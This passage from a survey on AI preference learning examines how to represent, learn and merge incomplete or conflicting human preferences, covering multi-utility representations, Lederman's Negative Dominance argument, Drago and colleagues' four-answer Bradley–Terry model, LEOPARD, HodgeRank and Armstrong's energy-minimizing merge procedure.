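Another objection is that the mind may contain nothing that matches the definition. One commenter on *One-step hypothetical preferences* suspected that "preference" is only a name we give to patterns in people's actions. A commenter on the full proposal argued that people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only relative to some simplified model of them. If so, a system has no "actual preferences" to check its results against, and the best it can do is model people as they want to be modeled.

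Armstrong accepts much of this. He replied that people have no *consistent* preferences, so the system should look for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties. He also thinks we construct the final utility function rather than discover it. So accuracy can't be the only test of the method, and we also have to ask whether people would endorse what it produces.

Charlie Steiner (2019), in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, accepts the aim but doubts that we know how to read mental models. He thinks an AI system would need an artificial version of the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining behavior by beliefs and desires. A system that learned only to predict people might describe them as cells or molecules, and nothing in that description would correspond to a value. For example, someone who wants to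 be "healthy" might later be happy to become a cyborg, but a system that had recorded her wish as a description of her organs would try to preserve the organs.

A commenter replied that people learn each other's values despite having different brains, and that any very capable AI system must be good at applying what it learns to new cases. Steiner answered that predicting someone's answers to familiar kinds of questions is a different skill from extending their values to situations where their own answers would be unreliable. Chatbots have since become fluent in everyday concepts such as health, which makes his worry about cells and molecules less pressing, but his answer about unfamiliar situations still seems right.

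*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes some progress on including a person's mental model in the mathematics. It considers an evaluator who judges an AI system by what she believes it did, which may differ from what it actually did. If we know how her beliefs depend on what she sees, we can learn all we need from her feedback, provided that any two reward functions that would lead her to give the same feedback also assign the same value to what the system actually did. This approach uses a model of her beliefs to interpret her feedback, but it doesn't extract partial preferences from her mind.

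Armstrong's own demonstration doesn't do so either. It uses an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes, and he wrote the robot's partial preferences and their weights himself. He wanted to use a real machine learning system, but couldn't find one with suitably conflicting models that was transparent enough to read.

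## Representing and learning preferences with gaps

Armstrong's partial preferences leave many situations unranked, although he meant to combine them eventually into one utility function. A system could instead keep the gaps, but it would then need a way to represent an incomplete ranking and a way to learn one from people's answers.

### A set of utility functions

Aumann's theory without completeness gave each person one utility function, whose numbers can't show whether she prefers an option or just hasn't ranked it. Later economists solved this by giving each person a set of functions. Efe Ok did so in 2002 for options without risk, and in 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok did so for lotteries. They dropped completeness and kept von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms. Under some mathematical conditions on the range of outcomes, there is then a set U of utility functions such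 that a person ranks x at least as high as y exactly when

u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U

where each function values a lottery at its expected utility. This is a multi-utility representation. The person prefers x to y if no function ranks x lower and at least one ranks it higher. She is indifferent if every function gives x and y the same number. If one function ranks x higher and another ranks y higher, x and y are incomparable for her.

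In the earlier example of Sartre's student, joining was 4 points better for the fight than staying and 4 points worse for his mother, and the more useful post added a point for the fight. Suppose he would reject any weight on the fight below 0.4 or above 0.6, with the rest going to his mother. Two functions, one with a weight of 0.4 on the fight and the other with 0.6, are enough to represent him, because any weight in between gives a value between theirs.

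| Option | Value with weight 0.4 on the fight | Value with weight 0.6 on the fight |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | 0 | 0 |
| Original post | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| More useful post | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Post that adds 3 points for the fight | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Both functions rank the more useful post above the original one, so he prefers it. One function ranks both posts above staying and the other ranks both below it, so he has no preference between staying and either post. The small improvement argument describes this pattern. A big enough improvement does create a preference, since both functions rank the last post above staying. If he accepted every weight from 0 to 1, no improvement for the fight could create that preference, because a function that gave weight only to his mother would always rank staying higher.

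A set of functions can represent gaps in preferences but not cycles. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, every function in the set ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, so none can rank C above A.

### A coin toss between two trades

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) shows that the multi-utility approach has a strange consequence for gambles. A shopper might like apples and oranges but have no settled rate for exchanging them. She can't rank giving up two oranges for four apples against keeping what she has, and she can't rank giving up two apples for four oranges against it either.

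Now someone offers her a coin toss between the two trades. On average she would gain one apple and one orange, which she would like. If each of her utility functions is a weighted sum of apples and oranges, the toss has higher expected utility under all of them than keeping what she has, so she prefers it. Yet whichever way the coin lands, she gets a trade that she doesn't prefer to what she had.

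Lederman proposes a principle, Negative Dominance, that rules this out. If someone prefers one lottery to another, she must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. For people with complete preferences, this amounts to the undisputed claim that a lottery isn't better than another if its best outcome is no better than the other's worst.

It is tempting to blame the averaging. But Lederman derives the same result from the independence axiom and a weaker assumption, that the shopper values a gamble at its average when only one kind of fruit is at stake. Writing (4, −2) for four more apples and two fewer oranges, the argument goes like this:

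1. A coin toss between (4, 0) and (−4, 0) is exactly as good for her as no change. So is a toss between (0, 4) and (0, −4).
2. By independence, a lottery that gives each of these four outcomes an equal chance is also exactly as good as no change.
3. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Both replacements add fruit and take none away, so by independence the new lottery is better than no change.
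4. Two outcomes of the new lottery, (0, 4) and (−4, 4), have the same number of oranges. A toss between them is exactly as good as their average, (−2, 4). In the same way, a toss between (4, 0) and (4, −4) is exactly as good as (4, −2).
5. By independence, the new lottery is exactly as good as a toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). She therefore prefers this toss to no change, although she prefers neither of its outcomes.

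Lederman proves a version of this for shoppers who dislike risk or who care less about each extra apple. The argument requires gaps both for trading apples away and for trading oranges away. It would be odd, though, if a shopper could rank every trade in one direction but not in the other.

One reply is to accept that she prefers the toss, since if she took it 100 times, she would almost certainly end up with more of both fruits. This is a good reason to take a long series of tosses, but Lederman's example involves only one toss.

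Another reason for doubt is that similar principles have failed. One is that someone can't rank two gambles on a coin toss if she can rank neither their outcomes on heads nor their outcomes on tails. Suppose the student can choose between two coin tosses. In the first, he joins on heads and stays on tails. In the second, he stays on heads, with a small gift for his mother, and joins in the more useful post on tails. He can't rank the two outcomes on heads or the two on tails, but the second toss is clearly better because it gives the same chances of improved versions of the same two things. The philosopher Caspar Hare discussed this kind of case in 2010. It isn't a counterexample to Negative Dominance, because the student prefers the more useful post to the original one.

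Lederman himself would rather give up independence. He constructs a consistent theory in which a lottery is worth its average only when the person can rank all its possible outcomes against each other. Under this theory, a toss over apples and a toss over oranges can each be exactly as good as no change, but a coin toss that decides between those two tosses isn't. People usually violate independence to avoid the worst outcomes, and Lederman admits that this motive doesn't explain the violation here. He also found no simple formula for utility under his theory, which makes the theory hard to use in a learning system.

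Another way to satisfy Negative Dominance is to keep a set of utility functions and add more extreme ones. One of these could give 1 to any outcome that leaves the shopper with at least as much of each fruit as she has now, and 0 to all others. This function ranks keeping her current fruit above the toss between the trades, so the functions no longer all rank the toss higher. But it also ranks keeping her current fruit above a coin toss between gaining 100 apples and losing one, so she could no longer prefer that gamble either.

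This affects a system that takes risks on someone's behalf, but not choices between outcomes known in advance, such as two chatbot answers that a person can read in full.

### Letting people answer "incomparable"

Drago and colleagues use the multi-utility idea to learn preferences from comparisons. An expert watches two recordings of behavior, such as two drives by an autonomous car, and says whether the first is better, the first is worse, they are equal, or they are incomparable. They assume that the expert scores each drive on several values, such as speed and safety, and that her answer depends on the differences between the two drives' scores on each value. A difference of (2, −2) means that the first drive is 2 points better on speed and 2 points worse on safety.

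Drago and colleagues think any model of such an expert should meet four conditions about her most likely answer:

- It should be "better" when the first option is ahead by the same amount on every value and this amount grows without limit.
- It should be "worse" when the first option is behind in the same way.
- It should be "equal" when all the differences are close to zero.
- It should be "incomparable" when the first option is ahead on some values and behind on others, and these differences grow without limit.

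They then prove that these conditions make training harder. Training lowers a penalty, or loss, and this is easiest when the loss is convex, or shaped like a bowl, because moving steadily downhill then leads to the lowest point. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between two scores. But with two or more values, no model that meets the four conditions has a convex loss for every answer.

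To see why, follow the differences (x, −x) as x goes from very negative through zero to very positive. "Incomparable" should be the likeliest answer at both ends, and "equal" should be likeliest in the middle. We would therefore expect the loss for "incomparable" to be low at the ends and high in the middle, like an upside-down bowl. The only way to avoid a hump is for "incomparable" to have the same probability everywhere on the line, and the proof rules this out too:

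1. Suppose that all four losses are convex and that "incomparable" has a constant probability p. This must be more than 1/4, because "incomparable" is the likeliest of four answers at the ends. It must be less than 1/2, because "equal" is likelier still in the middle.
2. "Equal" is less likely than p at the ends and more likely than p in the middle. With a convex loss, this can happen only if its probability falls to zero at both ends.
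3. At each end, "better" and "worse" then share the remaining 1 − p. Both are less likely than p, so each has a probability of more than 1 − 2p, which is above zero.
4. The losses for "better" and "worse" therefore level off at both ends. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat, so these two probabilities are constant as well.
5. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, "equal" is also constant. It is zero at the ends, so it must be zero in the middle, where it should have been the likeliest answer.

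Without a convex loss, training can get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the lowest point overall. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error for their model. One part of the bound shrinks as the expert makes more comparisons. The other is proportional to how often she answers "incomparable", and more data doesn't reduce it. For two values, they also give a procedure that finds the lowest point by solving a finite number of convex problems.

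The proof may matter less in practice than it seems. Most reward models are neural networks, and developers train them successfully even though their loss is already non-convex in the network's parameters.

### The multi-objective Bradley–Terry model

Drago and colleagues' own model gives each of the four answers a score. If there are d values and the differences on them are δ₁ to δ_d, the scores are

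- better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- worse: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ√d × s + β

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how far they spread around their average. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. A higher α makes the expert readier to answer "equal", and a higher β makes her readier to answer "incomparable" whatever the options are. The parameter γ controls how strongly she reacts to conflict between values.

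With a single value, the spread is always zero. If we also remove the answer "incomparable", we get Davidson's model of ties, and if we remove "equal" as well, we get the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

In an example with two values, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0. If the difference is (2, −2), the total is 0, so "better" and "worse" both score 0. "Equal" scores 0.5. The standard deviation is 2, so "incomparable" scores 2√2, or about 2.83. The exponentials of the four scores are 1, 1, 1.65 and 16.9, which gives "incomparable" a probability of 16.9 / 20.6, or 82%. If the difference is (2, 2), the standard deviation is 0, and "better" has the highest score.

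| Difference on the two values | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (2, 0) | 31% | 4% | 19% | 46% |

The last row looks wrong. The first drive is faster and just as safe, so the values don't conflict, but the most likely answer is "incomparable". This happens because the standard deviation rises whenever the differences are unequal in size, even if none of them favors the other option.

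Drago and colleagues show that a lower γ solves this problem for two or three values. With two values, γ must be below 1/√2, or about 0.71. At 0.5, a difference of (2, 0) gives 40% "better" and 30% "incomparable", while (2, −2) still gives 53% "incomparable". With three values, γ must be between about 0.31 and 0.61. With four or more, no γ both avoids the problem and meets the original conditions. This is a serious limit, since someone choosing between two jobs may care about pay, interesting work, colleagues and the commute.

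The model also contains a complete ranking. The ratio of "better" to "worse" answers depends only on the sum of the differences, so removing the other two answers would leave a Bradley–Terry model whose utility function is the sum of the values. For the student, the more useful post differs from staying by (5, −4). With the parameters above, the model predicts that he will call them incomparable 99% of the time but would pick the post 73% of the time if he had to choose. A multi-utility representation doesn't single out one function in this way. Here, the units of the values already fix an exchange rate, and the answer "incomparable" mainly shows where the person wouldn't apply it.

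### What four answers can identify

The probabilities depend only on the total and the spread of the differences, which limits what a system can learn from them. With suitably varied comparisons, it can recover the total. With two values, it can also recover each value, but it can't tell which is which, and it can't tell how strongly they conflict because doubling the spread and halving γ leaves every prediction unchanged. With three or more values, infinitely many sets of values have the same totals and spreads, so the system can't identify the expert's set, however many answers it gets.

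Drago and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated expert who compares routes through a grid of 25 cells. She cares about reaching a target cell and about staying near the top row. From 5,000 of her answers, the method recovered both goals well. When they added a third goal, avoiding obstacles, some of the penalty for obstacles showed up in the other two learned goals. The simulated expert answered exactly according to the model, and the learning program was given the correct γ. The test therefore illustrates the mathematics but can't show whether real people answer this way.

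The method also assumes that developers know how many values there are. Drago and colleagues think this is reasonable because developers can decide which criteria matter, such as speed and safety, and tell the expert. They suggest that developers who don't know the number could try several and keep the one that best predicts new answers. Finding the smallest number of values that can reproduce a given ranking with gaps is much harder. Even deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The assumption is realistic for a driving test with a short list of criteria, but nobody has such a list for everything a person cares about.

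### Partial orderings, ensembles and models of indecision

Some methods accept feedback with gaps but still learn a single reward function. One is LEOPARD, introduced in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025). It treats all feedback as partial orderings, which rank some pieces of behavior and leave others unranked. A comparison ranks one piece of behavior above another. A demonstration of how to do a task ranks above everything the system has tried so far, and a demonstration of what not to do ranks below all of it.

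For each piece of behavior that ranks above something else, LEOPARD computes the probability that a person would pick it from a group containing it and everything ranked below it. If a demonstration has a reward of 2, the system's three attempts each have a reward of 0, and the reliability parameter β is 1, the probability of picking the demonstration is e² / (e² + 3), or about 71%. Training adjusts the rewards to make such picks more likely. Pairs that the feedback leaves unranked add nothing to the loss.

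Brown and colleagues prove that if the loss falls below log 2, or about 0.69, the reward function agrees with every ranking in the feedback. But like Aumann's single utility function, it also fills the gaps in the preferences, and the finished rewards don't show where those gaps were.

LEOPARD was tested on four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making a four-legged robot walk. When it had both comparisons and good demonstrations, it outperformed two existing methods on all four. A program generated all the feedback from a known reward function, so any gaps in the data came from questions nobody had asked. The tests therefore don't show how well LEOPARD handles a pair that someone tried and failed to rank.

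Wang proposes keeping the gaps by using several reward models, each giving slightly different weights to the same objectives. The system would prefer an option if every model ranked it first, and would treat the choice as hard if the models' rankings differed. Wang takes this idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury whose members each hold one of the rankings she could reasonably have. In Wang's choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, one model might put a little more weight on price and another a little more on architecture. The models would still rank the cities differently if Lisbon were slightly cheaper, so the system would pass the small improvement test.

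This implements a multi-utility representation in software, and it depends on where the weights come from. Machine learning researchers often train several models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of too little data. If developers trained Wang's models that way, disagreement could mean that the person has no ranking or just that she hasn't answered enough questions. Developers would instead have to choose the range of weights deliberately, using evidence of which trade-offs she accepts.

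The method also has limited ability to represent ties. Wang expects the models to all rate two options as equal when the options are identical. But a shopper can be exactly indifferent between two different bundles of fruit, and models that weight apples and oranges differently would not all rate those bundles as equal. Wang presents the proposal as a conceptual sketch, without an experiment, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model.

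Only the models of indecision have been tested on data from real people. In the kidney study where some participants could ask for a coin flip, McElfresh and colleagues turned several theories of indecision from philosophy, psychology and economics into mathematical models and tested them on the participants' answers. But the coin flip was the only answer for people who didn't want to choose, so someone who thought the patients had equal claims would give the same answer as someone who couldn't compare them. Drago and colleagues' format lets people separate the two.

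There is some evidence from psychology and economics that letting people decline to choose helps. Drago and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and others, in which people who could postpone a choice chose more consistently than people who had to make one. A model with incomplete preferences also explained their behavior better than the standard model of rational choice. The experiment supports the general approach but doesn't test any of the formulas above.

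### What "I can't decide" can mean

All these methods are harder to use because "I can't decide" doesn't always mean that a person's values conflict. Following earlier work, Drago and colleagues distinguish real conflict between the options from cases where the expert lacks information, finds the request ambiguous or isn't thinking clearly. Their model focuses on conflict and uses β, the part of the "incomparable" score that doesn't depend on the options, to account for the other causes.

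They can estimate β separately if the expert sees differences of the same kind but different sizes. Going from (1, −1) to (2, −2) doubles the part of the score that comes from conflict and leaves β unchanged. This works only if confusion is equally common for all pairs. If larger differences are also harder to understand, for example because the recordings are longer, the model will count some of the confusion as conflict.

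Other experiments that Drago and colleagues cite suggest that similarity matters too. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found that people postpone a decision more often when the options conflict. In 1997, Ravi Dhar found that people also postpone more often when the options are about equally attractive. A person can therefore leave an answer blank because each option has a large advantage over the other or because the options barely differ.

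The game about human oversight shows that a system should react differently to these cases. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person with one utility function who can't tell two options apart when their utilities are too close. If the robot already knows her utilities, it gains nothing by deferring to her, because it can tell which option is slightly better and she can't. But if she can't choose because she has two conflicting utility functions, there may be no better option, so deferring to her remains reasonable if she can report the conflict.

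People may not be able to tell interviewers which case they are in. Wang doubts that adding "incommensurable" to the list of answers would work, because respondents would have to distinguish it from indifference and uncertainty, which takes careful philosophical training. Relying on trained experts would solve that problem but would record the values of a small, unrepresentative group. People who don't want to think about a hard question, or who have no attitude to the options at all, may also choose "incommensurable" as an easy way out.

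This objection is strong against a single extra button but weaker against follow-up questions, which don't require anyone to understand the word "incommensurable". If someone can't decide between two treatments, an interviewer could first explain the question again and then give her any facts she asks for. If she still can't decide, the interviewer could try the small improvement test. Repeated forced choices could also help, since Ok and Gerelt Tserenjigmid showed in 2022 how to separate indifference from indecision in data where people's choices vary.

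Even a correct diagnosis may become outdated. Wang and Chang think people can settle a hard choice by deliberating, without learning new facts. The student might decide after a week that he is above all a son, and from then on prefer to stay. His earlier answer would have been accurate when he gave it, but a system that treated it as permanent would keep recording a gap he had closed.

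## Merging partial preferences into one utility function

Drago et al. and Wang try to keep the gaps in a person's preferences, while Armstrong wants to fill them to produce a single utility function. He prefers a utility function because he thinks that a self-modifying AI system is more likely to keep it unchanged than a looser set of preferences, and that it is easier to move from one system or situation to another. In *Ultra-simplified research agenda* (2019), he admits that any way of handling contradictory preferences "will be contentious", but he thinks someone has to spell one out so that others can criticize it.

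### The procedure

Armstrong's procedure has five steps:

1. Group the judgments that are about much the same thing.
2. Extend each group to situations the person wasn't thinking about.
3. Give each group a weight, which measures how strong it is relative to the others.
4. Combine the groups into one utility function.
5. Use the person's meta-preferences to raise or lower the weights, and combine the groups again.

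When there are several levels of meta-preferences, the procedure starts at the top. Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes it as sorting the judgments by level and merging one level at a time, with each result changing how the next level is merged.

For example, a person's fear of being mugged might extend to pain, violence and theft in every possible world, but it would still cover only that one concern. For a simple judgment such as "the more people smile, the better", Armstrong's rule assigns utilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 to four worlds that differ only in whether 0, 1, 2 or 3 people are smiling. Any world that the judgment doesn't rank gets 0.

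When judgments conflict, the choice of scale can determine which one prevails. *Toy model piece #2* (2019) considers one judgment that a particular world is better than all the rest and another that a particular world is worse than all the rest, with the rest equal in each case. If both judgments are about the same world out of 100, scaling each utility function to run from 0 to 1 makes them cancel out, and all 100 worlds tie. Armstrong instead considers a scale on which each function has an average of 0 and a maximum of 1. The first judgment then gives the disputed world 1 and the others about −0.01, while the second gives it −99 and the others 1, so the second far outweighs the first. Armstrong defends this result on the grounds that following the second judgment rules out only one world, whereas following the first would rule out 99.

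### Why simple addition fails

Armstrong's first idea for step 4 was to add up the extended judgments, each multiplied by its weight. In *Toy model piece #5* (2019), he shows what goes wrong with five judgments, each of weight 1. Each gives ½ to the better option, −½ to the worse one and 0 to everything else.

| Judgment | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | ½ | 0 | −½ | 0 | 0 |
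| A over B | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | 0 | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| B over D | 0 | ½ | 0 | −½ | 0 |
| B over E | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| Total | 1 | 1 | −1 | −½ | −½ |

A and B get the same total, although the only judgment that compares them favors A. B ties with A because it also beats D and E, which nobody compared with A. If the person also judged B better than a sixth option, F, B's total would rise to 1½, which is higher than A's.

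If we asked the person to compare A with D and E, she might combine judgments she has already made, that A is better than B and B is better than D. Her answer would then be composite, and Armstrong wants only simple judgments as data.

The distance between A and C is also too large. With only the judgments A over B and B over C, A would be 1 point above C. Adding the judgment A over C raises the distance to 2 points, even though the first two judgments already imply that A is preferred to C.

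### The repair

Armstrong's solution is to treat each weight as a target. If someone judges H better than G with a weight of w, the utility of H should be w higher than the utility of G. When the targets conflict, we choose the utilities that miss them by the least overall. He calls the total miss the energy. If each judgment i compares just two options, the energy of a utility function U is

E(U) = Σ wᵢ × (wᵢ − (U(Hᵢ) − U(Gᵢ)))²

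where Hᵢ is the better option and Gᵢ the worse one. For a judgment that ranks more than two options, such as the one about smiles, the squared term becomes an average over the pairs it ranks, so that long lists don't count for more than short ones.

All the weights in the example are 1, so each better option should be 1 point above the worse one. We can find the lowest energy as follows:

1. Only differences matter, so set B to 0.
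2. D and E each appear in one judgment, so both can meet their targets exactly. Each gets −1.
3. The other three judgments contribute (A − C − 1)² + (A − 1)² + (−C − 1)².
4. This expression stays the same if A and −C trade places, so at the minimum C = −A. It then becomes (2A − 1)² + 2(A − 1)².
5. The slope of this curve is 12A − 8, which is zero when A = 2/3. So A gets 2/3 and C gets −2/3.

A is now above B, and B is halfway between A and C. The distance from A to C is 4/3, which is less than the 2 points that A over B and B over C would give on their own, but more than the 1 point that A over C would give alone. If we add the judgment B over F, F gets −1 and the other values don't change.

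The repair also changes the effect of repeating a judgment. Simple addition would double its effect, but under the energy formula two judgments of weight 1 about the same pair still put the options 1 point apart. This is sensible if the system has merely asked the same question again. Separate reasons can still add up when they concern different features. If smiles and clean air are each worth 1 point, a world with both is 2 points above a world with neither, because adding each feature is a separate step worth 1 point. But if the system recorded the two reasons as judgments about the same pair of worlds, it would average them to 1 point. The result therefore depends on how the earlier steps sort the judgments.

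### One weight with two jobs

The weight appears twice in the formula, once to set the target and once to determine how much meeting that target matters. Armstrong recognizes that these could be separate, but he thinks they generally go together in people, so that someone who only slightly prefers H to G doesn't care much whether the final ranking puts H first.

Sartre's student is a counterexample. He only slightly prefers the more useful post to the original one, but he is completely sure of it, because the posts differ in only one respect. Suppose this preference has a weight of 0.1. Suppose he also leans towards joining when asked about each post separately, but his answers vary a little, so his preference over staying has a weight of 1 for the original post and 0.8 for the more useful one. If staying has a utility of 0, the formula gives the original post 0.98 and the more useful one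 0.83. This reverses his most certain preference because of a small inconsistency between two much less certain ones.

Setting the target and the weight separately solves this. If we keep the target of 0.1 for the comparison between the posts but multiply its squared miss by 10 instead of 0.1, the more useful post gets 0.96 and the original one 0.87. The system would then need two numbers for each judgment, one for how much better an option is and one for how certain the person is.

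### Least-squares ranking on a graph

Statisticians use nearly the same calculation to rank films or websites. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) describes a method now known as HodgeRank. The method represents each option as a point and draws a line between two points if someone has compared them. Each line has a number for how strongly people prefer one end to the other. HodgeRank then finds the scores whose differences come closest to these numbers, again by minimizing a weighted sum of squares. Here the weight of a line is usually the number of people who compared the pair, which keeps the strength of a preference separate from the evidence for it.

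Like Bradley–Terry scores, these scores fit exactly only if the numbers add up to zero around every loop. Otherwise, HodgeRank splits the numbers into a part that comes from scores and a leftover part that circulates around loops. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the original numbers. In Armstrong's example, the squares of the five targets add up to 5. The differences between the final utilities account for 4⅔ of this and the leftover for ⅓, so the utility function represents about 93% of what the person said, measured by sum of squares.

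Jiang and colleagues call the size of the leftover a "certificate of reliability" and think every ranking should come with one. They also distinguish inconsistencies within triangles of options from those that appear only around longer loops. Suppose food lovers have no consistent ranking of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The inconsistencies are then local, so we can trust the ranking of the two groups but not the ranking within each.

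HodgeRank also shows that simple addition went wrong because it treats a missing comparison as a tie. If every pair has been compared and all the comparisons count equally, the best scores are proportional to each option's total, as in a Borda count, so simple addition gives the same ranking as the energy formula.

The exact numbers still depend on how the misses are counted. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimizing the misses themselves instead of their squares, which makes the result less sensitive to a few extreme answers. In Armstrong's example, the distance from A to B could then be anything from 0 to 1, so A and B might tie again.

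### What happens to a cycle

The shopper who prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3 and box 3 to box 1 has three target utility differences. If each target is 1, the best compromise gives the boxes equal utilities and misses every target by 1. Someone who was indifferent between the boxes would get the same utility function.

The leftover is 3 for the shopper with the cycle, which accounts for all of her stated preferences, and 0 for the indifferent shopper. Armstrong's procedure produces only the utility function, so a system that used it would lose this information, though it could easily keep the leftover as well.

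If the weights are unequal, the strongest judgment wins. With a weight of 3 for box 1 over box 2 and 1 for each of the others, the formula ranks box 1 first, then box 3, then box 2. This respects the strong judgment and reverses both weak ones, which is reasonable if the weak ones were mistakes. But the shopper's cycle came from judging by several criteria, and Jiang and colleagues point out that cycles needn't come from error and that even one person can have them this way.

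A large leftover doesn't prove that someone has cyclic preferences, though. Sartre's student had a gap in his preferences rather than a cycle, but HodgeRank would find a cycle in his forced choices, as would the cyclic reward model from Huang and colleagues.

### Groups that no judgment links

The energy formula doesn't determine the relative utilities of options that no chain of judgments connects. Suppose the person had made only two of the five judgments, A over C and B over D. A should be 1 point above C, and B should be 1 point above D, but we could move A and C up or down together without changing the energy. Armstrong's convention is to give every linked group the same average. A and B then get ½, C and D get −½, and E, which is in a group of its own, gets 0. The utility function ranks A above D and E, although the person never compared A with either.

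When a reader asked why the averages should be equal, Armstrong answered that "we don't currently have any information allowing us to distinguish" between the groups. That is a good reason not to favor one group, but it doesn't justify ranking members of different groups against each other. Setting the averages equal creates such a ranking as much as any other choice would.

The convention gives a poor result for the two judgments from the reader of *Toy model piece #1*, one about social connection when basic needs are met and the other about a safety net in extreme poverty. If each judgment has a weight of 1 and no other judgment links them, extreme poverty with a good safety net gets a higher utility (½) than a life with basic needs met but little social connection (−½).

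The problem gets worse if we describe poverty in more detail. Suppose the person distinguishes between a good safety net, a weak one and none at all, with 1 point between each. To keep the average at 0, these get 1, 0 and −1. Extreme poverty with a good safety net now scores higher than either of the lives in which basic needs are met, just because we added a worse kind of poverty to its group.

Armstrong's answer, that a third judgment has to supply the missing comparison, works here. Anyone, if asked, would judge that having one's needs met with little social connection is better than poverty with a good safety net. If this judgment has a weight of 10, the four original situations get 0, 1, 11 and 12, in the order we would expect.

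But the position of every situation in one group relative to the other now depends on a single weight. If that weight should have been 2 instead of 10, every distance between the groups is off by 8 points. We can't detect this mistake from the leftover, because a judgment that isn't part of any loop always meets its target exactly. To check the weight, we would need at least one more comparison between the groups.

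The convention does more harm when the person has no comparison to give. She may have judgments about life in a society where people live for 500 years and about life in a society like ours, but no view about which society is better. Asking her won't reveal a ranking, but the convention assigns one anyway.

A system could leave the groups unlinked instead. Without the convention, many utility functions have the lowest energy, one for each way of moving the groups up and down. If we keep only the rankings on which all of these functions agree, we get a multi-utility representation in which options from different groups are incomparable. A reader of *Ultra-simplified research agenda* similarly proposed inferring a person's preferences under several theories of mind and keeping whatever stayed the same.

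This would preserve the gaps between groups but not those within them. In the five-judgment example, all the options are linked. The formula gives D and E the same utility and ranks C above both, while simple addition ranks C below both, although the person never compared any two of these three options.

The student's gap disappears in the same way. Suppose he judges joining better than doing nothing, because of the fight, and staying better than doing nothing, because of his mother. If both judgments have a weight of 4, the formula turns his gap into a tie between joining and staying. A small improvement can break that tie. If joining in the more useful post has a weight of 5, it ranks above staying.

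### The sorting robot

Armstrong ran into the problem of unlinked groups in his own demonstration, *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), which uses the imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs. The objects arrive on a conveyor belt that moves one square to the right at each step and eventually carries them out of the room. The robot can pick them up and put them on the floor or in a bin.

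The robot judges that a red cube is better in the red bin than on the floor, better on the floor than in the blue bin, better in the red bin than in the blue bin, and better on the floor than on the belt. It also judges that moving right on the belt is bad for any object. Because its answers vary with the phrasing of the question, each judgment has an average weight and a standard deviation. The first merge uses only the averages, so it treats variation in the answers as noise, much as the Bradley–Terry model does.

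The robot has matching judgments about blue eggs but cares less about them, so Armstrong subtracts a fixed amount from each weight. For eggs, this removes the judgment that the floor is better than the belt, which was already weak. No judgment then links eggs on the belt with eggs anywhere else, so the convention gives each group an average of 0.

Suppose the belt has four squares and each step to the right lowers the value by 1 point. The squares then get values of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, while the floor gets 0. An egg on the left half of the belt is worth more than an egg on the floor, though the robot's only judgment about the belt is that moving along it is bad. Armstrong calls these values "very odd" and thinks common sense would never make them positive. They seldom affect what the robot does, because it can lift objects off the belt before they leave. But if the run ended with an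 egg at the left end of the belt, the robot would get a bonus.

The next step removes the odd values. The robot has a meta-preference that only judgments involving the bins should matter, and this meta-preference has enough weight to cancel the two judgments that don't involve them. Armstrong wrote the meta-preference himself, and without it the robot would have kept the odd values.

Meta-preferences change the weights of judgments rather than the final utilities, so they can have surprisingly large effects. The values along the belt cover a wide range because each step adds to the last, but they all come from one judgment with a small weight. A meta-preference that outweighs that judgment removes them all, however long the belt is.

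A second meta-preference is that cubes and eggs should be treated alike. It moves the two weights in each matching pair toward each other, each by at most the meta-preference's own weight. For example, if the weights for a cube and an egg are 5 and 4, a meta-preference with a weight of 0.25 changes them to 4.75 and 4.25. A weight of 0.5 would make both 4.5.

Armstrong also considers a meta-preference about the merging itself, to subtract each judgment's standard deviation from its weight so that unstable answers count for less. He merges the judgments once with this change and once without it, then takes a weighted average of the two utility functions. The first gets the weight of the meta-preference, and the second gets a default weight that the designer, not the robot, chooses. If the default is very high, the robot's views about how to merge its preferences have almost no effect.

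In this model, the extension step also determines how the robot treats new kinds of objects. Suppose purple cubes start to arrive. The robot could ignore them, treat each as partly a red cube and give it a smaller reward, or put purple objects in two spare bins between the red and blue ones. All three rules treat every object the robot has seen before in the same way. Armstrong leaves the choice to machine learning, to a default or to the robot's meta-preferences.

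### Preferences about oneself

Some preferences are about who does something or what kind of person one is. Armstrong wants to understand black holes himself, which is different from wanting someone to understand them. He calls these identity preferences and thinks they may be more fragile than preferences about the world. If they are added together with other preferences, a large enough gain elsewhere can make up for losing one of them completely. He therefore suggests combining them with a smoothed version of the minimum, so that the worst-satisfied preference counts most.

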